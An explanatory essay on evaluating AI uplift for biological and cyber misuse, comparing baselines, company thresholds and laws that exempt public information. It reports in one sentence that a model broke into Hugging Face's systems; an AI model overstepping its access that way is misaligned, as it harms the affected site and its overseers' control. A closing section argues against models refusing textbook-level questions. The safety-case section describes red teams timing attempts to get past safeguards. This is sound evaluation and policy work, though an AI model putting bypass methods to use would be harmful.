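With this design, people may carry over what the model taught them from one task to the other, and the two tasks are rarely equally hard. METR adds that success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure, and that work that could be misused needs closer oversight. It wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now.

### When a written score predicts practical ability

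A high score on written questions is good evidence of practical ability when the part of the task the user needs help with is done on a screen, such as choosing materials or interpreting a result. The score is also more informative when the user can already do the bench work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) considers a novice who designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice's lack of manual skill would then hardly matter, though the people running the laboratory might notice what they were being asked to make.

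The same score is much weaker evidence of how much a model would help a novice working alone. The models in the Active Site trial included OpenAI's o3, which had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. As with TroubleshootingBench, experts wrote those questions and knew which details to mention. A beginner with a dish of dying cells has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, judge whether the answer makes sense and then follow it.

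Newer tests cover more of that work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks built on raw experimental data, because the tidy charts and images selected for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary results. In *LabBench* (unrelated to the older LAB-Bench), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) test how well agents decide what to do next. They gave agents real laboratory records up to the point of a decision and graded the agents' choices against the laboratory's. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria.

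The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they already had the knowledge they needed. A closed-book test of that knowledge would therefore overstate how well they could run a project by themselves. It might fairly indicate how much they could help an expert who can supply the hint, which is another reason to expect trained people to gain more than novices.

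Evaluators can't run an eight-week trial for every model. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running a few large ones, finding the exact points where a model helps or misleads people, and turning those points into tests for any new model. The novices' badly worded questions would suit such a test better than questions polished by experts. The test would still measure only the advice, so researchers would need more laboratory trials to learn how often people can physically carry out good advice.

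## Choosing what to compare the model with

The written and laboratory uplift trials mostly compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet. The demand for this comparison came from a 2023 argument over whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models.

### The 2023 debate over open models

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues (2023) argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, partly because they could help people make biological weapons. The paper used Anthropic's description of a dangerous model as one that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a "non-LLM baseline of risk", the risk without large language models.

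The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn then checked all the paper's citations on biological risk and argued, in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), that none gave good evidence for the paper's conclusion. The best evidence came from Anthropic. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its models, and the company judged that a model without safeguards could help a bad actor work faster than with the internet alone. But Anthropic didn't publish the data, or say whether anyone had spent 150 hours looking for the same information online. Most of the other evidence relied on a single experiment with no control group.

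1a3orn proposed two requirements for any such argument. The *Principle of Substitution* requires evidence that models provide information people can't easily get elsewhere. The *Blocker Principle* requires evidence that a lack of this information is what stops people. If something else, such as access to materials, makes up 99.9% of the difficulty, a model can remove only the other 0.1%.

The first principle is a good reason to include a control group, but neither it nor the comparison of a model with a library accounts for how a model helps people apply information.

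The arithmetic behind the second principle is misleading when an attacker has to overcome every obstacle, because the chances then multiply. Suppose 10% of people could get the knowledge right and 1% could manage everything else. If the two are independent, 0.1% would succeed. A model that raised the 10% to 50% would raise the success rate to 0.5%, a fivefold increase. But because of the other obstacles, the success rate cannot exceed 1%, however good the model is.

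Because there was no control group, Seger and colleagues had little evidence for how large the danger would be. The lack of one also didn't prove them wrong, since they were writing about models that didn't exist yet.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the criticism into a procedure. They measure the marginal risk of open models against existing technology, closed models or some other reference point. Their procedure has six steps:

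1. Name the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The steps on defences can change the answer. For example, a model that writes fraudulent emails adds little risk if spam filters catch its emails as reliably as they catch those written by people.

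Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps. Four gave no evidence of marginal risk, including the one on biology, which also left out the existing risk. They add that a study with such gaps isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open models increase the risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes it as unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

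### Five possible baselines

The choice of comparison group can change an uplift figure more than the model does. In the invented example of 100 laboratory questions, people with web search scored 40, and people who also had the model scored 60. The table adds four other comparison groups, also invented.

| What the comparison group has | Correct answers out of 100 | Gain with the new model and web search |
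|---|---|---|
| Only what they already know | 15 | 45 |
| Web search without AI | 40 | 20 |
| Web search and the AI tools of 2023 | 45 | 15 |
| Web search and the developer's previous model | 54 | 6 |
| Web search and the best model already available | 58 | 2 |

A comparison with people who have *no tools* measures how much the internet and the model together add to what someone already knows. It helps check that the task is hard, but it overstates what the model adds, because 25 of the 45 points come from web search.

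*The internet without AI* is the usual baseline, and comparing a model with it shows whether access to AI makes a difference. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) report in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that tests for dangerous uses typically compare a model's output, explicitly or implicitly, with what an internet search provides. But a determined person may have other sources. 1a3orn asked whether Anthropic's result would have been the same if the comparison had been with someone who also had biology textbooks or a subscription to academic journals.

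An evaluator who compares the model with *tools as they stood in a fixed year* can measure how much people's abilities have grown since then. The reference point doesn't move each time a company releases a model, so results from different years are easier to compare. But nobody is limited to the tools of 2023 any more, so the gain of 15 points doesn't predict what would happen if the developer withheld the new model. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire their closed models, so an evaluator may have to use an open-weight model from the chosen year.

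*The developer's previous model* shows what an upgrade changes for existing users. It can reveal a sudden jump in capability that calls for more testing. But a small gain does not show that the new model is safe, because the old one may already have been dangerous.

*The best model already available* shows what a release would add to what people can get anyway. OpenAI made this comparison in August 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a biology test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. So the release seemed to add little, at least on this test. But the best models also scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate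 of expert performance, which comparing models only with each other would not have shown.

It is also hard to tell which models a given person can use. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A smaller model with the same score could therefore add a lot for someone with a laptop. A closed model with the same score isn't equivalent either, because its developer can screen requests and withdraw the model. But Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because their safeguards can fail. The fairest comparison is with a closed model that has its safeguards on, used by a misuser who has some time to look for ways around them.

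### How small steps add up

Suppose people succeed at a dangerous task 10% of the time with a developer's first model, and 14%, 18%, 22% and 26% of the time with the next four. The developer has promised not to release a model that raises the success rate by more than five percentage points, and it compares each model with the one before.

| Release | Success rate | Rise since the previous release | Ratio to the previous release | Rise since the first release |
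|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | | | |
| Second | 14% | 4 points | 1.40 | 4 points |
| Third | 18% | 4 points | 1.29 | 8 points |
| Fourth | 22% | 4 points | 1.22 | 12 points |
| Fifth | 26% | 4 points | 1.18 | 16 points |

Every model passes, but the success rate has more than doubled, and nobody has decided that a rise of 16 points is acceptable. If the developer reports ratios, each new model appears to add less danger than the one before. This is the *ratchet* argument against comparing each release with the last. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes the same argument, calling it the "boiling frog".

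Small steps are also hard to detect. Researchers would need about 1,030 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 14%, but only about 87 to detect the rise from 10% to 26%. A developer that compares each new model with the previous one in trials of ordinary size could find no significant increase four times in a row.

When there are several companies, each can point to a rival's latest model and release something slightly stronger, so no single company has to make all the increases. Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk.

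The reply is that withholding a model changes little when an equally capable one is already public. If anyone can download a model that gives people a 22% success rate, a company that withholds a similar model deprives honest users of it and hardly hinders dishonest ones. Withholding the fifth model would prevent a rise of at most four points, however much the rate had already risen.

This is a good argument about a single release, provided that the equally capable model stays public. If a company publishes weights because a rival sells access to an equally capable model, it makes a risk permanent that the rival could have removed by ending access. The argument also doesn't help a company whose model would be the first at its level.

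A developer could report both the four-point increase over the best available model and the 16-point increase since a fixed starting point. The four-point increase is relevant to whether withholding this model would do any good. The 16-point increase shows how much the danger has grown, and a government might respond with measures that don't depend on any one developer, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

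### Recommendations on the reference point

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, limits on risk usually apply to the increase AI causes. They want developers to state that increase in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise can mean very different numbers of deaths. If heart attacks killed 500,000 people a year and sharks killed 20, a 5% rise would mean 25,000 more deaths from heart attacks and one more from sharks.

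They firmly recommend defining the baseline clearly, but they don't choose one. They ask whether it should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company may count its own or only its competitors'. They also worry that if companies allow for models their competitors are expected to release, each could behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

Koessler and colleagues also doubt that anyone can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to base decisions on the estimates alone. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the information needed is split between companies, which know about their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers. The researchers therefore recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds, which are easier to test, and using limits on risk to help set them.

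Raman and colleagues see value in comparing a new model with other models, but not as the only comparison, and they reject outright basing open-weight release decisions on a comparison with earlier open-weight releases. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they propose treating the risk as intolerable when a model is substantially more useful than internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals. This prevents the ratchet, because a rival's new model doesn't raise the baseline. But a model could exceed the limit while adding nothing to what people can already download, so a regulator would still have to decide whether blocking it was worthwhile.

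Raman and colleagues propose that "substantial" has to mean more than detectable, so that developers aren't punished for running sensitive tests. They also want a margin of safety, especially for open weights, and suggest a limit about halfway to the level of a human expert. If a trial's margin of error includes the limit, they want a larger trial.

### When the internet includes AI

An internet-only control group was easy to arrange before chatbots but is harder to arrange now. Zhang and colleagues' control group used Google's plain "Web" tab, which removes the AI answer at the top of the results page but leaves any AI-written articles and forum replies in the results below, so participants who follow every rule may still read a model's explanation.

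Like cheating in the control group, this makes the measured gain smaller even though the model is as helpful as before.

Comparisons between years also become unreliable. If the control group's score rises from 40 to 50 over two years while the score with models rises from 60 to 70, trials at the start and end of that period will both report a gain of 20 points. Someone who reads only the gains will conclude that nothing has changed, even though people with models can now do considerably more.

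The error can also make the gain from the model look larger. Poor AI-written pages may crowd out better ones, and people used to asking a chatbot may have become worse at ordinary searching. The control group would then do worse than a similar group in 2021.

One solution is to give the control group a stored copy of the web from before late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. That copy also lacks every scientific paper published since, so the internet-only baseline becomes a fixed-year baseline. A cheaper solution is to add a third group that uses ordinary search, including its AI answers. The gap between that group and the group with the model shows what the model adds to the tools people use now. The gap between the two control groups roughly shows how much the AI in ordinary search helps.

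### From uplift to an estimate of risk

Relative uplift is a poor guide to risk unless you also know the *base rate*, which is how often the harm happens, or an attempt succeeds, without the model. The two cases below are invented.

| | Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio | Attempts a year | Extra successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare, difficult attack | 0.01% | 0.05% | 5 | 10 | 0.004 |
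| A common online fraud | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The rare attack has the larger ratio, but the model adds one successful attack every 250 years, compared with 1,000 successful frauds every year. The rare attack could still be the greater danger if each success did a million times as much harm as a successful fraud. An evaluator therefore needs to know the number of attempts and the harm per success as well as the uplift.

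In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break a risk into scenarios and, for each one, multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They first do this for attackers who use little or no AI, drawing on historical rates and incident reports. Then they estimate how a model of a given ability would change each quantity. The difference between the two results is the marginal risk.

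When an attacker has to complete several steps to succeed, doubling the chance of completing any one of them doubles the overall chance of success. If a step usually succeeds without the model, the model can't improve its chance by much. In their work on cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues don't estimate uplift for steps with a baseline success rate above 85%, where even a perfect model would raise the overall chance by a factor of less than 1.2.

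Alternative routes reduce the effect of uplift, as the Principle of Substitution describes. For example, an attacker who can try two independent ways to complete a step, each with a 30% chance of success, will succeed 51% of the time. If a model doubles one route's chance to 60%, the combined chance rises to 72%, which is only about 1.4 times as high.

Trials have measured few of these steps, so Murray and colleagues ask experts. They show an expert a benchmark task, say that it is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, and ask how likely a criminal group with that model would be to complete the step. Experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them, giving a lowest and highest plausible value as well as a best guess. To check that reviewers were reading the estimates critically, the researchers falsified three of twelve estimates before showing them to one expert, who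 objected to all three. His objections show that he was paying attention, but they don't confirm the other nine estimates. A single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

A *Monte Carlo simulation* combines the uncertainties by drawing one plausible value for every quantity, calculating the risk, and repeating this many times. This avoids multiplying all the highest values together, a very unlikely combination if the errors are independent. For example, if three quantities could each be three times too high or too low, multiplying the extremes gives a possible error of 27 times. If the three errors are independent, a range with the same level of confidence extends only about 6.7 times either way. Experts' errors are often related, though, because someone who overestimates one step may overestimate them all. Murray and colleagues therefore take all the values in a given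 draw from the same expert.

The method doesn't account for the possibility that a higher chance of success would attract more attackers. Murray and colleagues say it probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, enormous losses.

Baselines are especially uncertain for events that have never happened. If nobody had carried out a certain kind of attack in 50 years, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% a year. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates a much lower risk that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic, and past experience therefore can't confirm that estimate.

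Righetti considers a hypothetical trial in which AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. He also supposes that AI can help with a satisfactory plan of attack. Without further safeguards, he estimates, the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were 0.1% without this AI assistance and 0.6% with it.

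The overlap between the two ranges doesn't imply that AI might make no difference, because much of the uncertainty, such as how many people would want to try, affects both estimates in the same direction. The ratio between the estimates, about seven, is therefore probably less uncertain than either estimate. The weakest part is the imagined trial result. The Active Site trial found no such gain with mid-2025 models, although it was too small to rule one out.

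### Counting the time an attacker will spend

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, base their calculation on time. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set level. Theirs uses a *time-cost curve*, which gives a novice's chance of success after a certain amount of work, and an estimate of how long novices are willing to keep trying. The annual risk is

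R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how many people invest that much time. The integral is simply the average chance of success, weighted by how long people persist. The uplift is R with the assistant minus R without it.

The calculation includes safeguards as lost time, which a red team measures by recording how long it takes to get forbidden answers from the assistant. For example, if each month of useful help requires two more months of getting around the safeguards, someone achieves as much in three months with the protected assistant as in one month with an unprotected one.

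| Time invested | Share of people who invest it | Success without the assistant | Success with no safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 20% | 1% | 8% | 2% |
| 9 months | 10% | 6% | 20% | 8% |
| **Average** | | **0.8%** | **5.0%** | **1.2%** |

With ten attempts a year, the expected number of successes is 0.08 without the assistant, 0.50 with an unprotected assistant and 0.12 with a protected one. The safeguards reduce the uplift from 0.42 successes a year to 0.04. They work mainly because most people give up early. If everyone persisted for nine months, the protected assistant would add 0.2 successes a year.

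Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false. One is that the number of attempts stays fixed. If the assistant encouraged five more people to try, the protected version would lead to 0.18 successes a year, and its uplift would be 0.10 instead of 0.04.

The developer also has to decide which other assistants people can use in the column that excludes its own. If a rival already sells an assistant with the same abilities and equally strong safeguards, the figures in that column become 0%, 2% and 8%, and the new assistant's uplift is zero.

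## How company thresholds and laws count public information

The choice of baseline can affect which safeguards a model needs once a company or legislature writes it into a rule. A model that recites a dangerous textbook may need no extra safeguards if the rule excludes information people can find elsewhere, but strong ones if the rule is based only on the model's output.

### Who is helped, how much, and compared with what

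Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Assistance is "counterfactual" if it adds to what the novice could have done with OpenAI's specified baseline, unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

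Other companies have published comparable policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework. The table compares thresholds from the 2025 versions of these four policies and OpenAI's. Companies revise these documents often. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, a higher level than the one in the table.

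| Company | Who is helped | How much | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | The model can "significantly help" them obtain and use a weapon | Not stated in the threshold |
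| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | "Uplift" that results in additional expected harm at severe scale | Not stated, though "additional" implies a baseline |
| Meta | Depends on the scenario | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Existing tools and resources |
| Amazon | People who aren't experts in the subject | "Material uplift" that lets them reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Other publicly available research or tools |

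Amazon's wording comes closest to excluding public information outright. But Amazon doesn't define "material", and the other companies' adjectives are no more exact. If a trial found that people scored 40 without a model and 60 with it, two careful readers could disagree about whether the 20-point gain was material, meaningful or significant. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, says it is unclear even which capability OpenAI's High threshold refers to.

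The word "uniquely" makes Meta's threshold demanding in a different way. If two models would each enable the same attack, a literal reader could conclude that neither enables it uniquely. Whether Meta's model meets the threshold then depends on whether "existing tools" include a rival's model.

OpenAI's higher threshold, Critical, has no baseline year. A model reaches it in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to the right equipment, it can complete every step of making a threat without human intervention. The lack of a baseline is easier to defend here, at least for new threats, because no public source describes a threat nobody has thought of. But an expert might have invented the new threat without the model, and the threshold includes no way to account for that.

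OpenAI also uses a baseline to decide which dangers to track. One of its five criteria is that the danger must be "net new", meaning that people without advanced AI couldn't bring about the outcome using existing tools and resources. OpenAI again gives 2021 as an example date for those tools. It says Meta's framework partly inspired the criteria.

A danger can be net new even if every relevant fact is public. OpenAI asks whether the same kind of attacker could already have achieved the outcome at the same scale and cost. If a state laboratory could do something in 2021 and a lone graduate couldn't, a model that enables the graduate creates a net new danger. This is a better question than whether the information is public, because people can't always use the information they can find. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* to requiring a danger to meet every criterion before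 OpenAI tracks it. His objection has some force for the net new criterion, since AI can make an old danger much more common without making it new.

### The effect of fixing the year

Suppose novices score 20 on a harmless task with the tools of 2021. They score 30 with everything published since then but no AI, 50 with the best model already available, and 52 with OpenAI's new model.

The new model is associated with a gain of 32 points over the 2021 baseline, but only two over the best available model. OpenAI's choice of the 2021 baseline therefore avoids the ratchet, in which each release looks harmless beside the last one. Once a model has crossed the threshold, an equally capable successor crosses it too, even if similar models have become free to download.

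The drawback is that 10 of the 32 points come from papers and websites that appeared after 2021, which novices could have read without any model. A strict reader of OpenAI's wording would still count these points towards the threshold, because the information wasn't available in 2021. The distortion is small while the date is recent, but it grows every year and is probably largest in fields where new methods are often made public.

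A baseline of "tools available in 2021" also differs from a baseline of "no AI", because OpenAI was already selling access to its language model GPT-3 that year. GPT-3 was too weak for the difference to matter much in practice.

An evaluator can't easily limit a control group to the tools of 2021, because even with a stored copy of the old web, its members would remember what they had learned since. OpenAI mostly avoids this problem by testing models without human participants, and its precautionary use of the High label makes the exact baseline matter less. A company that wanted to argue that its model fell just short of the High threshold would have to account for the 2021 baseline much more carefully.

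OpenAI doesn't apply the biology threshold's 2021 baseline to all its thresholds. It measures a model's effect on OpenAI's AI research against its researchers' 2024 baseline, and its High threshold for cybersecurity refers to removing "existing bottlenecks", with no date. A bottleneck that public AI tools had already removed by 2026 might no longer count as existing, so the cybersecurity baseline could rise as public tools improve, which the fixed date in the biology threshold prevents.

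### Whether the 2026 rewrite changed the baseline

OpenAI announced changes to its safety rules in August 2026, after one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the dataset-sharing site. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the changes as a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises only to "evolve" the framework and describes new work on monitoring, alignment and security during training, but does not mention the 2021 baseline.

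No replacement seems to have appeared by early December. On 1 September, OpenAI judged Astra under the existing framework in *Path to Astra*, which links to the announcement of the April 2025 version. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new training practices as still in progress. The November system card for GPT-6.2, as Mowshowitz quotes it, still classifies models as High or Critical. So the 2021 baseline remains in place, and the announced changes concern what a model might do during training more than what it might tell a novice.

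OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May 2026, explains how the company intends to comply with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new document sorts biological and chemical capabilities into three tiers, and the second repeats the High threshold, including the year 2021.

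The examples are more informative than the definitions. Tier 1 covers models with little advantage over public information or search engines, and models that give experts minor uplift. OpenAI's examples include finding relevant papers and gathering public information "within distinct domains". Tier 2 covers help that resembles talking to an expert, that a non-specialist would struggle to get from the open internet or manuals, and that leads to successful troubleshooting.

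Under the Tier 2 description, public information can still count if a non-specialist would struggle to get it. The phrase "within distinct domains" also suggests that a model combining findings across several fields might do more than Tier 1 allows, although OpenAI doesn't say so.

Two Tier 1 examples are hard to reconcile with the rest. Alongside literature searches, OpenAI lists "step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters" and troubleshooting common failures, which for a novice may be most of what an expert would provide. Tier 2 also includes troubleshooting, so the difference may be whether the failure is common or one that a non-specialist couldn't easily look up. OpenAI doesn't say which failures count as common, and this is a narrow distinction to base a decision about safeguards on.

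OpenAI's cybersecurity tiers have a similar problem. Tier 1, the lowest, includes help equivalent to public resources, such as documented information about known flaws, but also "material technical assistance" to active operations that use known methods. Material assistance can therefore fall in OpenAI's tier of least concern, while material uplift is a sign of serious danger in Amazon's policy. A regulator can learn very little from the word "material" unless the company attaches a measurement to it.

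### California, New York and the EU

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. One such risk is that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, by giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

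The definition excludes risks from information a model outputs if that information is also publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose AI model).

The last condition settles one dispute about baselines by preventing a company from citing a rival's chatbot as the public source. The company can still cite a book or website, even one that appeared last week, so California's baseline changes as new material is published but not as new AI models are released. OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021, so neither affects it.

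AI-written web pages complicate this exemption. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a forum, the forum is arguably a source other than a foundation model, even though a model wrote the text. On that reading, information from a model could become exempt because someone posted it online. A court could avoid this result by asking where the information originally came from, but then a developer would have to trace the origin of ordinary web pages, which is often impossible.

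The exclusion covers only information that a model outputs, so it may not protect a developer whose agent carries out a cyberattack itself. The law also uses the word "assistance" for the danger but "information" for what it excludes. A developer could argue that assistance consists of information, while a regulator could answer that it also includes choosing, ordering and correcting that information for one person. No court seems to have decided which reading is correct.

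An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar exclusion for information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. SB 53 doesn't mention an ordinary person and instead requires that the information be public in a substantially similar form. This shifts the emphasis from how hard the information is to get to how closely the public version resembles the model's.

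The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, that the legislature passed in June 2025 had no exclusion for public information. It concerned "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model caused or materially enabled. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer's conduct had to be a substantial factor in it, and the harm had to be foreseeable and reasonably preventable. Public information could matter under that test, because a developer could argue that the attacker could have used public sources instead of the model. That argument would depend on the facts of each case.

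New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. If the amended definition of catastrophic risk includes California's exclusions, the two states will treat public information the same way. Otherwise, a risk could count in New York but not in California.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, has no exclusion for public information. The dangers it describes include significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors. A model can lower a barrier using only public material, for instance by translating a paper the user couldn't read.

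The EU code is more specific about testing than companies' voluntary policies are. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the intention to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities among the elements of those policies. Signatories to the EU code must elicit a model's capabilities as well as realistic misusers could, and test it with tools equivalent to those it will have in use. If a product includes web search, the test should therefore include it, and the score should not be lowered because the user could have opened the same pages. A company that tests without live internet access, as Anthropic now does, would presumably need a good stored copy of the web to meet this standard.

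The code lists human uplift studies among the possible methods, so a comparison with public sources can still count as evidence. It also allows a company to do less testing when its model is similar to, or safer than, a reference model. But the reference model's own risks must be considered acceptable, so it isn't enough for a company to show that its model is no worse than a dangerous one that everyone can download.

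OpenAI's compliance document has to satisfy both regimes. Its definition of systemic risk uses California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion but leaves out California's exclusion. It also sets a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework, which defines "severe" harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### Three things that might be "already public"

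The phrase combines at least three questions, although it sounds like a yes-or-no property of a fact: whether a source exists, whether the user can get it, and whether the user can get the same use out of it. The earlier example of a laboratory pump that loses pressure after cleaning applies here too.

Suppose the only source for the correct seal size is a journal article that costs $40. Anyone may buy it, so in one sense it is public. Under OpenAI's High threshold, the comparison person has "unlimited" access to the tools of 2021, which probably includes subscriptions. Under SB 1047, a court would have asked whether $40 was reasonable for an ordinary person, and it may well have been. But 1,000 such articles would cost $40,000, and each purchase would leave a record. Judging the articles one at a time misses both obstacles. A sensible reading would treat the single article as public, but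 the collection as public only for someone with access to a university library.

Suppose a chemistry paper reports that a cleaning fluid makes one type of rubber swell. A manufacturer's parts list shows that a certain pump's seal is made of that rubber, and a forum post describes a different pump losing pressure because of a swollen seal. Nobody has written that the fluid will disable the first pump, but a model that reads all three sources can work it out. If "the information" in California's law means each of the three facts, it is public, but if it means the conclusion, no source contains it in any form. The second reading seems better because the user receives and acts on the conclusion.

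Finding every fact a project needs can also be difficult, even when each one is easy to find. Suppose a project needs 40 public facts, and a novice has a 90% chance of finding each. If the chances are independent, the novice finds all 40 only about 1.5% of the time. A model that raises each chance to 99% raises the chance of finding all 40 to about 67%. An evaluator who checked the facts separately would see a gain of nine percentage points for each and might dismiss it as minor. In real projects, people notice gaps and go back to fill them, so missing a fact at first matters less than it does in this example, but separate checks would still understate how much the model helps.

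*A public text explained to a novice.* Finally, suppose the manual contains the whole repair procedure, but only engineers can follow its language. The model rewrites it in plain steps, asks what the owner sees, and corrects a mistake halfway through, without adding any facts about pumps. Whether the result has a "substantially similar form" to the manual depends on how much weight a court gives to form. A plain-language summary might well be similar enough. The manual contains nothing like an hour of questions and corrections, although a repair forum might offer something close.

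OpenAI's document supports either answer here, since it lists step-by-step guidance as a Tier 1 example and expert-like conversation as a Tier 2 example. The least arbitrary way to decide is to compare how novices perform with the public text alone and with both the text and the model. A company can do that for a few representative tasks, but not for every answer.

### The hydrogen bomb article

American law dealt with the problem of assembled public information long before chatbots existed. In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Its author, Howard Morland, had no access to classified documents and had used open literature, interviews and visits to facilities. The US government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication.

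It relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons no matter who produces it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A private citizen can therefore create restricted data by reasoning from public sources.

The government conceded that some of the article's contents were already public or declassified, but argued that it could still restrict public information that became dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated". The magazine replied that anyone with the same library could reach the same conclusions, and that the First Amendment protected the article.

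Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He didn't need to accept the government's broadest argument, because he concluded that the article contained important concepts he couldn't find in public sources. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, but he worried that a country with the means to develop such a weapon might move faster by using the article as "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys".

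The case ended without a final ruling. During the appeal, a newspaper in Madison published a letter by another amateur researcher that covered similar ground. The government then dropped the case, and the article appeared that November. Officials had also declassified a relevant report by mistake, and a public library at Los Alamos had it on its shelves. Information can become public by accident or in the middle of a lawsuit, so a rule that depends on whether information is public needs a set date for judging that.

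The case is a weak precedent for AI policy because it concerned a court order against a publisher, under a statute that covers only nuclear matters, and no appeals court ruled on it. The First Amendment restrains the government, so it doesn't apply to companies that limit their own models. Still, the judge's reasoning about blind alleys is relevant to information described as "already public", because someone who could eventually find the facts alone can still save years by learning which routes to ignore.

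The rule on *classification by compilation* is more precise. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, allows officials to classify a collection of individually unclassified items only if the collection reveals an association or relationship that the separate items don't, and that meets the ordinary standards for classification. A list of public phone numbers might qualify if it showed which offices worked together on a secret project, but its length alone wouldn't be enough.

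The order applies only to information that the US government owns, produces or controls, so it gives officials no power over a chatbot's summary of academic papers. Its compilation test is still useful for distinguishing two of the hard cases. The model's conclusion about the cleaning fluid meets the test because it reveals a relationship that none of the three sources contains. The plain-language repair procedure does not, because the whole relationship was already in the manual. The test therefore covers what a model adds by assembling facts, but not what it adds by teaching.

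### Whether to exclude public information

People who favour excluding public information usually argue first that counting it would be disproportionate. Most questions about dangerous subjects come from students, doctors, writers and curious people. A model that refuses to repeat what is in a textbook inconveniences all of them, and people with bad intentions can still read the textbook. A safety team that treats every public fact as a hazard also has less time to examine the help a model gives that people can't get elsewhere.

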